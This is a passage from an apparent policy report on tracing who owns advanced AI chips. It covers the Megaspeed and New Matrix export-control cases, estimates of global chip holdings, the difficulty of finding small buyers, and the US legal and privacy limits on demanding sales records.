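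Nvidia said that its staff had inspected the sites several times and accounted for all the chips. Megaspeed denied any illegal deliveries. The inspections could be decisive if staff used attestation to check running machines, but counting boxes or stickers would prove little, given the replicas in the Super Micro case. Nvidia did not say publicly which kind of check its staff had done.

A BIS official visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data center in September 2024 and, according to people The New York Times interviewed, found Nvidia hardware still in boxes. Hardware may be in boxes because a data center is still under construction, or because the owner plans to ship the hardware elsewhere after the inspection.

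The US Commerce and Justice Departments released the rest of the official account only on November 16, 2026, in a joint statement. The Straits Times reports that in May 2025 Commerce requested Nvidia's records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean officers. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

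Public trade data had already revealed part of this, showing that shipments to Megaspeed had stopped by late July 2025. Nvidia confirmed to The New York Times that October that there had been no new orders for months, but gave no reason. It also described Megaspeed as "a small commercial cloud" and reported no evidence of diversion, about four months after it had stopped selling to the company. Nvidia may have stopped selling purely as a precaution, but its public statements would have given readers the wrong impression of how much it trusted Megaspeed.

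Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang committed offenses related to suspected false declarations about server purchases. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, and the authorities barred her from returning. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue.

Megaspeed said in November 2026 that it had cooperated with American inspections. According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), it hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. If the firm checks every chip by attestation and publishes the results, the census could settle the dispute over missing hardware better than any trade record, though readers should consider that Megaspeed chose the firm and is its client.

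BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on November 23 without waiting for the census (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over the scandal on November 12, and the board reinstated him hours before BIS announced its decision, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

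BIS cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not claim diversion had occurred. The list names Speedmatrix and a Thai subsidiary, which is necessary while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. It also gives "7Road International" as another name for the Singapore and Thai companies, so a seller screening for that old name should now find them.

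Two weeks later, American prosecutors alleged that the Super Micro scheme had served Megaspeed and its customers. The allegation went well beyond what researchers had established from public records. They could show what Megaspeed imported, when, and from whom, but not where its money came from or where all of its chips went.

### An approved company with an empty office

Researchers and journalists can also use public records to check the government's own decisions. The Commerce Department approved a Chinese company, New Matrix, to build Nvidia's H200 chips into AI servers. Reporters from The New York Times went to the company's registered address in Beijing. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, the Turkish edition of the article by Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026), describes an empty gray shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, and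 the property managers had no record of it.

New Matrix was 17 months old. BIS advises sellers to check a customer's age and address, and neither check requires secret information. The empty office should have prompted questions before the approval, although it doesn't prove that the company is fake, because companies sometimes register at one address and work at another.

According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), Chinese corporate records link two of New Matrix's main owners to businesses associated with Wise Road, a Chinese private equity firm that Commerce put on the Entity List in 2024. A shared name can be a coincidence, but two matches to the same group make that less likely. Two analysts told The New York Times that New Matrix may be a front for firms linked to Wise Road. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

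Reporters had found a similar case in September. Maginfra, another approved company, had an office that looked unused. Analysts link the company to Inspur. BIS replied to the newer report that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks. It also said it had imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026, but neither figure shows how it checked New Matrix.

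Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* quotes Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, who doubts that either Commerce or Nvidia is doing enough to make sure companies follow the license terms. Haste may be one cause. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who say BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

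License approvals are also a poor measure of who has the chips. Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) cites confidential documents that The Washington Post described. Its headline total is lower than the 879,000 chips that the House Foreign Affairs Committee cited a day earlier for sales to military-linked companies, so the figures probably cover different chips or licenses. Times of AI reports that Baidu, BYD and Tesla's Shanghai business each had approval for tens of thousands of H200s but had not bought their full quotas, and that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong.

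New Matrix was approved to assemble servers, so even if investigators identified everyone behind the company, they would still need its sales records to find out who received the finished machines.

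## Can the many small buyers be identified?

Most of the buyers that prosecutors and reporters have investigated spent millions or billions of dollars. A full count of AI chips would also have to include the universities, start-ups and small cloud companies that own a few servers each, and nobody has a list of them. But a handful of very large companies own most of the world's AI chips, and estimates of their holdings show roughly how many are left for everyone else.

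### What the largest companies own

Epoch AI estimates these holdings mainly from company accounts and has no sales records for individual chips. According to its *Methodology*, researchers first use each designer's revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips it has sold, then divide the total among owners. Nvidia has repeatedly said that its few largest cloud and internet customers account for about half of its data-center revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each customer's share. Microsoft's was about 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024, or 21 percent of its data-center revenue.

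The researchers check these shares against the customers' spending. When they assumed that Meta still provided 11 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, Nvidia's share of Meta's fast-growing capital spending appeared to shrink. That seemed wrong, so they raised Meta's share of the revenue to about 13 percent. They also allow for bulk discounts. If large customers make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, they get (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average price would suggest. If they make up half the market and get a discount of 5 to 10 percent, they receive 3 to 6 percent more chips.

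The researchers have better evidence for two companies. xAI, now part of SpaceX, keeps nearly all its chips at two sites near Memphis, so the researchers base their estimate on the capacity of those sites. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and the researchers estimate its later purchases from the power it has added since.

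Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use this work in *How to Catch a GPU* to study how governments could enforce a treaty on AI. They report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, they attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners.

The total of 20.2 million is almost certainly in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power, as of the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, and the Chinese share at just over 5 percent. Both figures fit that total. The number of physical chips is different, because Epoch AI counts 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, as about 250,000 H100-equivalents.

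Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Their 2025 share was 14.3 million H100-equivalents, and adding 0.55 million for xAI and 0.85 million for CoreWeave gives 15.7 million. The chips counted as traced therefore seem to be the estimated holdings of just seven companies, and an investigator couldn't use the estimates to find the owner of any particular chip.

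The 3.36 million in the "Other" category are not all a mystery either. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the main owners:

- "neoclouds," which are newer cloud companies that specialize in AI;
- projects that governments outside the United States support but companies mostly own;
- businesses that want their own machines for control or privacy;
- research organizations such as the American national laboratories.

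Tesla, also in this category, has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Any mistake about a large company also changes the remainder. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from "Other." According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), this had inflated the category by around 1 million H100-equivalents, the same amount that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay unaccounted for. Nvidia's chips make up most of the 20.2 million, so even an error of one percentage point in the largest customers' share of them changes the remainder by more than 100,000.

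The totals are also almost a year old. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is a tenth of the stock at the end of 2025.

Some of the missing chips probably don't belong to small buyers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The figure of 1.12 million for China excludes these chips. Epoch AI assumes that the largest customers did not divert their chips, so the smuggled ones should mostly be in "Other," and would make up a fifth of that category at the median estimate.

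### From missing chips to missing owners

If small buyers owned half of the million unaccounted-for H100-equivalents, the number of owners would depend heavily on how many each owner had. The table treats each H100-equivalent as one H100 and assumes that all owners have the same number. The last column draws on Koopmanschap and Barten, except for the 16-chip entry.

| Chips per owner | Owners of 500,000 chips | Owners of 1 million chips | What an outsider might notice |
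|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 100 | Cooling equipment too large for the building |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 31,250 | 62,500 | Probably nothing, since two servers hold them all |

Satellites are little help in finding small holdings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that looks for data centers in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four of the smaller ones. Investigators looking for small holdings would depend mostly on records and informants.

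Real holdings vary in size, so a census could account for a large share of the chips and still miss nearly all the small buyers. Suppose half of the 500,000 chips are held in groups of 1,000 and the other half in groups of 16. An investigator who found all 250 larger owners would have accounted for half the chips but would still have 15,625 smaller owners to find.

### Why small purchases are hard to trace

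Small orders usually go through resellers, so Nvidia may not have the buyer's name. To list everyone who bought two servers, an investigator would need invoices from a large number of resellers in many countries, and some of those resellers will have gone out of business.

Even accurate records go out of date when owners resell their servers. If a start-up buys two servers, fails, and sells them to a university through a liquidator, the server maker's ledger still lists the start-up. The liquidator knows who bought them but may not have kept the invoice. After two or three such sales, the first invoice may be useful only as a starting point for interviews.

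Small companies also leave fewer records. A listed company publishes accounts and often announces its data centers, while a firm with five employees may have little more than a register entry and a tax file. Koopmanschap and Barten add that smaller sites employ fewer people and have a lower public profile. Some buyers may be private individuals, whose purchases raise privacy questions that a cloud company's purchases do not.

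Any reporting threshold leaves out the orders below it, which gives a buyer who wants to avoid attention a reason to split a large order. A group that wants 480 chips can have 30 companies order 16 each, and every order will look like a research team buying two servers.

### Linking orders from different sellers

If the 30 companies use 30 different sellers, no seller can discover the scheme from its own files, because each has records of only one of the companies and one modest invoice. Even an honest seller that checks its buyer's ownership may find only a local director who owns the company on paper. Sellers rarely show each other their customer lists, which are commercial secrets. A bank might notice one account paying several sellers, but the group can use several banks.

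An investigator with records from many sellers can look for details that the orders share, such as a bank account, a director, a delivery address or a phone number. Each shared detail links two orders, and the links can form chains. If orders A and B have the same director, and B and C were paid for from the same bank account, all three may have one owner, even though A and C share no details. The investigator then adds up the chips in each linked group and compares the total with the threshold.

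An investigator can expose the scheme without records from every seller. On average, the files of a random tenth of sellers will include three of the 30 orders, and the chance that they include at least two is 1 − 0.9³⁰ − 30 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁹, or about 82 percent. Two linked orders total 32 chips, which is enough to show that the owner has exceeded a 16-chip limit but not that the owner has 480.

The same search also produces false links. The 31,250 small buyers in the table form about 488 million pairs. If one in a million pairs of unrelated buyers shares a suspicious detail, the search will produce almost 500 false links, and a single false link can merge two large groups. Many true links will be innocent. Forty departments of a university might each buy a server, with different contacts and delivery addresses but the same payer.

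### 16 chips or 1,700

The lowest threshold under serious discussion is 16 H100-equivalents, from a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of AI far beyond human ability. Governments would have to put every cluster above the threshold in a facility that inspectors can monitor.

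Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 H100s partly by considering how much computation a cluster that size can do. An H100 at half its peak speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, where the treaty would start requiring approval to train an AI model, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where it would ban the training. The limit would also spare nearly all hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They acknowledge that clusters this small would be challenging to find, and that the limit might still have to fall to eight.

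Faster chips have already made the limit stricter in practice. By Epoch AI's conversion, a server with eight Blackwell chips equals about 20 H100s, so one such server would exceed the limit. Many buyers who would be below the limit with one H100 server would exceed it after their next upgrade.

The limit also applies to clusters, and a cluster can have several owners. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would count as a cluster, so three tenants of a shared data center with one server each might together exceed the limit without knowing each other. A company with one such server in each of three cities might stay below it if its network links are slow. Sales records can help identify the owners in both cases, but to apply the limit, inspectors would also need to know where the machines are and how they are connected.

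The US diffusion framework of January 2025, which BIS has since repealed, had a low-volume exception that let a company in most countries receive chips with a total processing performance of up to 26.9 million each year without a license. That is about 1,700 H100s, more than 100 times the limit in the draft treaty. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, that many chips would reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in about a week.

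BIS set its threshold to spare ordinary foreign customers the licensing process, while Scher and colleagues want theirs to prevent anyone from training a powerful model in secret. Either threshold would give buyers a reason to split their orders. Under the BIS exception, ten shell companies could together have received 17,000 H100s a year for one hidden owner, unless somebody linked the companies.

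### Would a census find nearly all the chips?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a study of security hardware for AI chips, consider what governments could do about older chips that lack such hardware. They would build a census from chip makers' records and any existing government registries. They think it could reach very high coverage "relatively easily" because a relatively small number of multinational companies own the vast majority of these chips, house them in a limited number of large data centers, and must already keep records for export controls.

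The ownership data support the first part of this argument. If seven companies own 78 percent of the computing power, a census could begin with their records. The argument about export records is weaker because it leaves out domestic sales. Aarne and Petrie also concede that perfect coverage would be quite difficult, partly because governments could press companies to falsify their records.

Koopmanschap and Barten's million unaccounted-for chips are only 5 percent of 20.2 million, and 95 percent coverage is very high by most standards, so the two estimates don't contradict each other. Neither side has tested its estimate, and "about a million" is a rough judgment about how many of the 4.5 million chips investigators could trace.

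They differ more over how much the missing chips matter. Aarne and Petrie think the unaccounted-for computing power could fall to a level comparable to that of consumer chips, and that a treaty governing the most powerful systems could tolerate this. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the missing million chips as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A million H100s in one place could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 17 minutes, but if they were split into separate groups of 16, each group would need two years. A census that gave only the total number of missing chips wouldn't show whether they were together or scattered.

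Missing chips that are harmless today may also become dangerous. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a training run that would take 16 H100s two years now would take them eight months if it started a year later. Barnett also warns that developers are getting better at training one model across many small clusters. For both reasons, the number of missing chips may matter more than their share of the total.

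Aarne and Petrie are probably right that governments could quickly account for most of the chips. But their argument depends on a few large buyers owning most of them, so it gives little reason to expect that a census would find the many small buyers who own the last million.

### How the draft treaty would find them

In Appendix D of the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues describe how governments would look for small owners. Everyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents would first have to declare them. Authorities would then collect several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors, and compare the purchases with the declarations. If a company bought ten servers and declared six, officials would ask about the other four. They could also interview technicians, inspect buildings, and pose as buyers or sellers of undeclared chips.

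The search would start with the largest clusters. Authorities would begin monitoring those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. Finding those between 16 and 100 would take up to two years. If a few clusters hold most of the chips, as Scher and colleagues assume, authorities would register most of the chips early but would not reach most of the clusters until later. But the treaty text gives governments only 120 days to inventory every cluster above the limit and move it into a declared facility, a deadline many would miss on the appendix's timetable.

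Scher and colleagues also rate sales records as very useful to domestic authorities for clusters of 1,000 or more, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or 16. For the smallest clusters, they have more confidence in mandatory declarations, undercover operations, surveillance of the black market, and payments to owners who come forward. These judgments are untested, but they are consistent with the problems with resellers and second-hand sales.

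Their ratings for international inspectors are harder to accept. They consider sales records very useful to these inspectors at every size down to 16, even though the inspectors might see only samples of the records that domestic authorities have in full. A sample could reveal a careless government count, but it would be much less likely to include one particular small buyer, especially one the government wanted to hide.

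Paying owners might work better than searching for them. Governments could buy the chips, including broken ones that somebody might repair, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their machines to a monitored site. Buying 500,000 H100s would cost roughly $16 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, though used chips should cost less. An owner who had obtained chips illegally might stay silent unless the offer included an amnesty.

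### Moving small buyers to shared data centers

Governments could also try to reduce the number of small owners. Barnett suggests reducing direct sales to small buyers and promoting cloud access instead, so that the chips stay in a small number of large data centers. This would help only with future sales, and Barnett does not say how small a buyer would have to be. For existing chips, Scher and colleagues propose moving clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. The owners would still own their chips and would use them remotely.

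Scher and colleagues don't consider this too burdensome, because many customers already rent computing power in the same way. Renting may be cheaper for someone who uses chips only now and then. Epoch AI assumes a rental price of $2 an hour for an H100 in one of its calculations. At that price, renting 16 all year would cost about $280,000, so 21 months of rent would equal the purchase price of $500,000. A team that needs them only a fifth of the time could rent for almost nine years before spending that much. Owners also have to pay for electricity, space and staff.

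A university that keeps its machines busy day and night would spend more by renting than by buying, especially if it uses them for five years or more. Its grant might also cover a one-time equipment purchase but not years of rent. A hospital's research group may have promised patients that their data will stay on its own computers. Researchers who study the hardware itself need to open the machines, measure their power use or change low-level software, which a cloud company is unlikely to allow.

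If small owners could keep their machines in a shared data center, they would avoid years of renting chips and still have something to resell. They would pay for the move and for hosting, and give up easy physical access. The operator's inventory could list every owner and serial number, which would be far better evidence than an old invoice from a reseller.

A ban on direct sales would be harder on start-ups. They could no longer buy chips and use them as security for a loan, and many would have to rent from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which also sell their own AI products. The neoclouds offer an alternative, but most began as small buyers too, and a strict limit could prevent new ones from starting.

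## What may US authorities demand, and what protects buyers' privacy?

American investigators can usually get the sales records of a company they suspect. To search for small owners, they would need the name of everyone who bought a chip, and no standing order requires sellers to give a US agency such a list. An agency's strongest powers come from export law, so its legal authority to demand a list depends partly on whether the chips left the country.

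### Demands on sellers

Under the EAR's record-keeping rules, BIS first asks a company in the United States for its records and encourages it to cooperate. If the company refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena (an order to produce documents or testify), and the Commerce Department can ask a federal court to enforce it. A company abroad that has to keep records under the EAR must produce them when BIS asks, even without a subpoena.

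Once any government agency requests a record, even informally, the company may not destroy it without that agency's written permission. This applies even after the five-year retention period ends, so if a company still has an invoice from 2020 when an agency requests it in 2026, the company must keep it. The rules also cover negotiations, so the California seller in the Georgia case should have kept its file on the Thai order even though no server shipped. But BIS exempts "sales summaries," so a company may discard a list of each customer's purchases and keep only the invoices, even though the list would be the quickest way to find a buyer.

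*Enforcement*, a section of the U.S. Code from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets BIS officials obtain books and records from anyone subject to the act, subpoena witnesses, inspect and seize controlled goods, and visit sites before granting a license or after a shipment. A witness cannot refuse to answer by invoking the privilege against self-incrimination, but an individual who claims it gets immunity, so prosecutors cannot use the answers against them. BIS therefore has to be careful about whom it questions.

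BIS may use these powers only to enforce export controls. A request for all of a seller's records on one suspicious reseller clearly qualifies, as did the Commerce Department's 2025 request for Nvidia's records on Megaspeed. A request for records on every buyer is harder to judge. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court let agencies demand company records without suspecting a particular violation, as long as the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too vague and the records are reasonably relevant. A demand for records of all Nvidia's export sales would probably pass that test.

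BIS's authority over domestic sales is less clear. To defend it, BIS could cite the straw purchasers in the Texas investigation, who allegedly made chips appear to be meant for American customers. A court would probably accept this argument more readily for large orders through a few resellers than for every card sold in the country.

Prosecutors can also use a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to indict. It can subpoena business records without probable cause, and since a Supreme Court decision in 1991, a company that objects that the records are irrelevant must show there is no reasonable possibility they will help the investigation. A grand jury investigating a smuggling ring could therefore get a distributor's entire customer list. But it can demand records only for a criminal investigation, and it cannot maintain a register of lawful owners.

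A search warrant lets agents take computers and phones without the owner's cooperation. A judge must first find probable cause that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what the agents may look for. Buying an AI chip in the United States is not a crime, so a warrant for the names of all buyers would almost certainly fail.

### What banks report

The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 and transactions they find suspicious. Other businesses must also report cash payments above $10,000. These cash reports are of little use for tracing chips, because server buyers normally pay by bank transfer. Banks must keep records of transfers of $3,000 or more, but they don't routinely send these records to the government. A $20 million transfer for servers may therefore go unreported, even though buying a single H100 in cash would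 trigger a federal report that names the buyer.

Investigators who do not know where a suspect banks can use section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, the 2001 antiterrorism law. An agency sends the suspect's name to FinCEN, which can have banks across the country search their records. The rule, published online in eCFR's *Information sharing between government agencies and financial institutions*, requires the agency to certify that it reasonably suspects the person or company of money laundering or terrorist activity, based on credible evidence. Investigators in the Florida case could plausibly have certified this, since prosecutors charged money laundering.

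FinCEN (2025) gives banks two weeks to report any matches. A bank's reply identifies the account or transaction but does not include the statements, and FinCEN stresses that the reply is only a lead. Investigators still need a subpoena or another legal order to get the documents. FinCEN had processed 8,125 requests by September 2025, only about 350 a year since the rule took effect. Of these, 7,239 were about money laundering.

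The search normally covers accounts from the past 12 months and transactions from the past six. If Sorrel Compute, the invented Malaysian buyer, paid its California reseller in April 2026, a standard request in December would miss the payment. Investigators can ask for a longer period, but they have to know they need one.

A section 314(a) request starts with a name and is used to find that party's bank, so it cannot produce a list of all chip buyers. FinCEN also could not certify every company that buys servers as a suspected money launderer.

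Section 314(b) lets banks voluntarily share information with each other. Sidley's *Beyond AML*, a law firm's note, explains that they may share almost any information about suspected laundering or fraud, except suspicious activity reports. This could help expose a buyer that splits its payments among several banks. But one of the banks must suspect something first, and an apparently normal start-up buying 16 chips might not seem suspicious.

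### Who may see the records

The records are more useful when investigators can compare them. The government can combine many of them, but outsiders can see almost none.

| Record | Who in government may use it | When an outsider may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Export filing | Federal agencies with an authorized official purpose | When the Commerce Secretary finds that secrecy is against the national interest |
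| License file or BIS investigation | Export enforcement agencies, others case by case, and Congress | When the Commerce Secretary finds that release is in the national interest |
| Suspicious activity report | FinCEN, bank supervisors and law enforcement agencies with access | Almost never, and leaking one is a crime |
| Bank's answer under section 314(a) | FinCEN and the agency that asked | No general right of access |
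| Grand-jury evidence | Prosecutors and officials who help them enforce criminal law | When a court orders disclosure or the evidence comes out at trial |

The export law requires enforcement agencies to exchange the licensing and enforcement information they need. BIS can therefore compare an export filing with a license application and with a bank's suspicions about the buyer. The law exempts confidential census answers and tax returns, which officials may disclose only where tax law allows it. Tax returns could help show who owns servers, because companies usually deduct the cost of servers they own from their taxable income.

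Grand-jury secrecy is a further obstacle. BIS agents can help prosecutors with a criminal case, but the agency generally cannot reuse grand-jury evidence for licensing decisions or civil penalties without a court order. Licensing officials may therefore lack some of the best evidence about who received diverted chips when they decide on later applications.

The chairman or senior minority member of a congressional committee responsible for export controls can demand any export license application. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, could therefore get Nvidia's applications without her Republican colleagues' consent. She could publish confidential material from them only if the full committee decided that keeping it secret was against the national interest.

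*Public Law 96-275* (1980) exempts export filings from public disclosure. The current regulation, *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information* (eCFR), also bars exporters from giving their own official filings to a foreign government, or to a nongovernmental organization or private individual "for any purpose."

Avellar and Grunewald want accredited auditors to compare the export filing with the invoice and the shipping papers, but the regulation, read literally, prevents an exporter from showing its auditor the filing. They suggest that BIS could share the data through a secure platform, which Commerce would have to authorize. Without the filing, an auditor could still check the invoice against the waybill, but could not find out whether the exporter had told the government something different.

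Customs may publish the outbound cargo lists of ships, and researchers can sometimes use them, though a shipper can ask to have its name and address withheld. The lists would not include the shipment to Speedmatrix described earlier, which went by air.

### Does the Constitution protect a buyer's name?

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. A demand for a sales list could violate the rights of the buyers on it or of the seller that has to hand it over.

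Buyers have a weak privacy claim because of *United States v. Miller* (1976). The Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his checks and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank and taken the risk that the bank would share it. This rule, known as the third-party doctrine, fits invoices well, since a buyer deliberately gives the seller its name, address and order.

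Congress added some protection two years later with the Right to Financial Privacy Act. A federal agency that wants a customer's bank records must generally use a formal procedure, such as a subpoena, and give the customer notice and a chance to object. But the act protects only individuals and partnerships of up to five people. It covers a researcher who buys a server from a personal account but excludes corporations, even those with one owner, so it does not protect most chip buyers. The act also has exceptions for grand juries and for reports that other federal laws require, including banks' answers under section 314(a). It does not apply to the chip seller's records.

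In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to records of which cell towers a phone had connected to. These records reveal almost everywhere a person goes, and nobody can use a phone without creating them. The Court distinguished them from bank records and left *Miller* in place.

On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended the exception in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a credit union robbery had obtained a warrant for Google's data on every phone within 150 meters of the credit union around the time of the crime. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users. The police narrowed the list to nine and then to three, and Google supplied those three names. Six justices agreed that this was a search, even though the data covered only two hours and the defendant had switched on the location feature himself.

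A list of chip buyers still looks much more like the records in *Miller*. It shows what a company bought on one day, whereas a phone's location history can reveal visits to a doctor, a church or a lover. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, wrote that a person's Amazon purchase history still falls "squarely within the third-party doctrine." He meant this as a criticism of the majority, because he thinks that purchases can be as revealing as locations and that the majority has no good way to distinguish the two. His dissent is not binding, but the majority did not claim to protect purchase records either.

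The majority wrote that a phone user does not share private information merely by "doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do." Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, asked whether the Court was giving the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial." A buyer who ordered a graphics card through a phone app might cite the majority's sentence, but the argument would be much harder to make for a company that negotiated the purchase of a $280,000 server.

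Gorsuch would ask whether the data are the customer's own property. The defendant in *Chatrie* could edit, export and delete his location history, and his contract with Google called it his information. A chip buyer normally has no such rights over the seller's ledger, so this test would probably not protect the buyer either.

Authorities would have more trouble learning what a buyer does with its chips. The U.S. Supreme Court treats emails and photographs as private even when they are on Google's servers, and a customer's files on a rented AI server look similar. A chip's location could also be sensitive if an individual keeps it at home. The majority cites an older case in which tracking a beeper into a house was a search because it could reveal whether "a particular article" was there. A government system that checked the location of every chip might therefore need different rules for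 homes and data centers.

*Chatrie* also leaves open whether a warrant can cover everyone in an area when the police have no suspect. The defendant compares the first step to a general warrant, which allows the kind of unlimited search the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent, and a lower court must now decide. A demand for a list of every chip buyer would also start without a suspect. As long as *Miller* applies, the government needs no warrant for such a list. If a court ever protected purchase records, the outcome of *Chatrie* could determine whether a warrant could cover all buyers.

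### The seller's own rights

Sellers can object to demands for their files even when buyers cannot. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, or risk immediate punishment. The Court held that hotels must first have a chance to challenge the demand before a neutral decision-maker. It did not question the city's power to make them keep registers.

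BIS's procedure meets this standard because a seller that resists a subpoena gets notice and a court hearing before any punishment for contempt. The government could probably require sellers to keep a register of chip buyers with the same protections. A rule letting agents walk into a reseller's office and read the register on the spot would be more legally doubtful. Courts allow such inspections in a few closely regulated trades, including gun dealing and junkyards, but nobody has established that chip selling is one of them.

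Regular reports, which sellers would send without being asked, are closer to those in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's requirement that banks report cash transactions above $10,000, partly because a bank is itself a party to the transaction, as a chip seller is. The Court did not decide whether the reports violated customers' rights, because the customers in the case had not shown that they made such transactions. Justice Lewis Powell, who voted with the majority, warned that significantly extending the reporting would raise harder constitutional questions.

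The $10,000 limit at issue in *Shultz* in 1974 is worth roughly $65,000 in 2026. Requiring a report on every eight-chip server would therefore cover much larger purchases, while a single H100, at about $31,000, would fall below that limit. A threshold of 16 H100s, or about $500,000, would be even easier to defend.

### The $200 cash reports

FinCEN tested the limits of bulk reporting in March 2025, when it ordered money services businesses, such as currency exchanges and money-transfer shops, to report cash transactions above $200 in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border. It was looking for drug cartels' money. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Novedades Y Servicios, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*, a small business near San Diego and its owner sued the following month under the Fourth and Fifth Amendments, among other grounds. Money Laundering News' *FinCEN's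 Southwest Border Geographic Targeting Order Faces Challenges* (2025) quotes their argument that the order "operates as a general warrant" because it covered private transactions without suspicion of anyone in particular.

In May 2025 a federal judge in San Antonio blocked the order for the companies in a separate lawsuit, *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses*, and found that it probably violated the Fourth Amendment. The judge also criticized FinCEN for ignoring the harm to legitimate businesses and failing to consider how cartels would respond. Two days later the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California (2025) blocked the order throughout its district. A court in El Paso also ruled for the businesses that June, according to the Institute for Justice (2025), which represented them.

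FinCEN let the order expire in September 2025 and issued another with a $1,000 threshold and wider coverage (Orrick, *Ninth Circuit affirms preliminary injunction of FinCEN's reporting order*, 2026). On July 13, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the California injunction by two votes to one, for a narrower reason than the one in San Antonio (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). McDermott's *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* explains that FinCEN could not impose a broad duty on a whole category of businesses without first publishing a proposal and inviting comments, and that the ruling casts doubt on the later orders too. All of these rulings are preliminary.

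A reporting rule for chips would be easier to defend than the $200 order. It would mostly affect companies spending at least tens of thousands of dollars, whereas someone who sends $250 to a relative in Mexico is usually a private individual with no link to a cartel. The number of reports would also be manageable. If half a million chips belong to small buyers with 16 each, as in the earlier example, one report per buyer would add only 31,250 to the about 20 million cash reports FinCEN already receives each year.

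The San Antonio court's question about cartels would be harder to answer for chips. An agency with no plan for linking split orders would mostly collect information about honest buyers. FinCEN chose which ZIP codes to cover, and the lawyers in the El Paso case complained that identical businesses a few minutes down the road did not have to report. A chip rule that covered distributors but not resellers would face the same objection.

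The appeals court's reason might not apply to BIS. The U.S. Code exempts BIS's work under the export law from the usual requirement to invite public comment on new rules, and from the usual route for challenging them in court. BIS could therefore act faster than FinCEN, though sellers could still raise constitutional objections. But the exemption covers only work under that law, which may not authorize a general reporting rule for domestic sales.

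### Reaching purchases inside the United States

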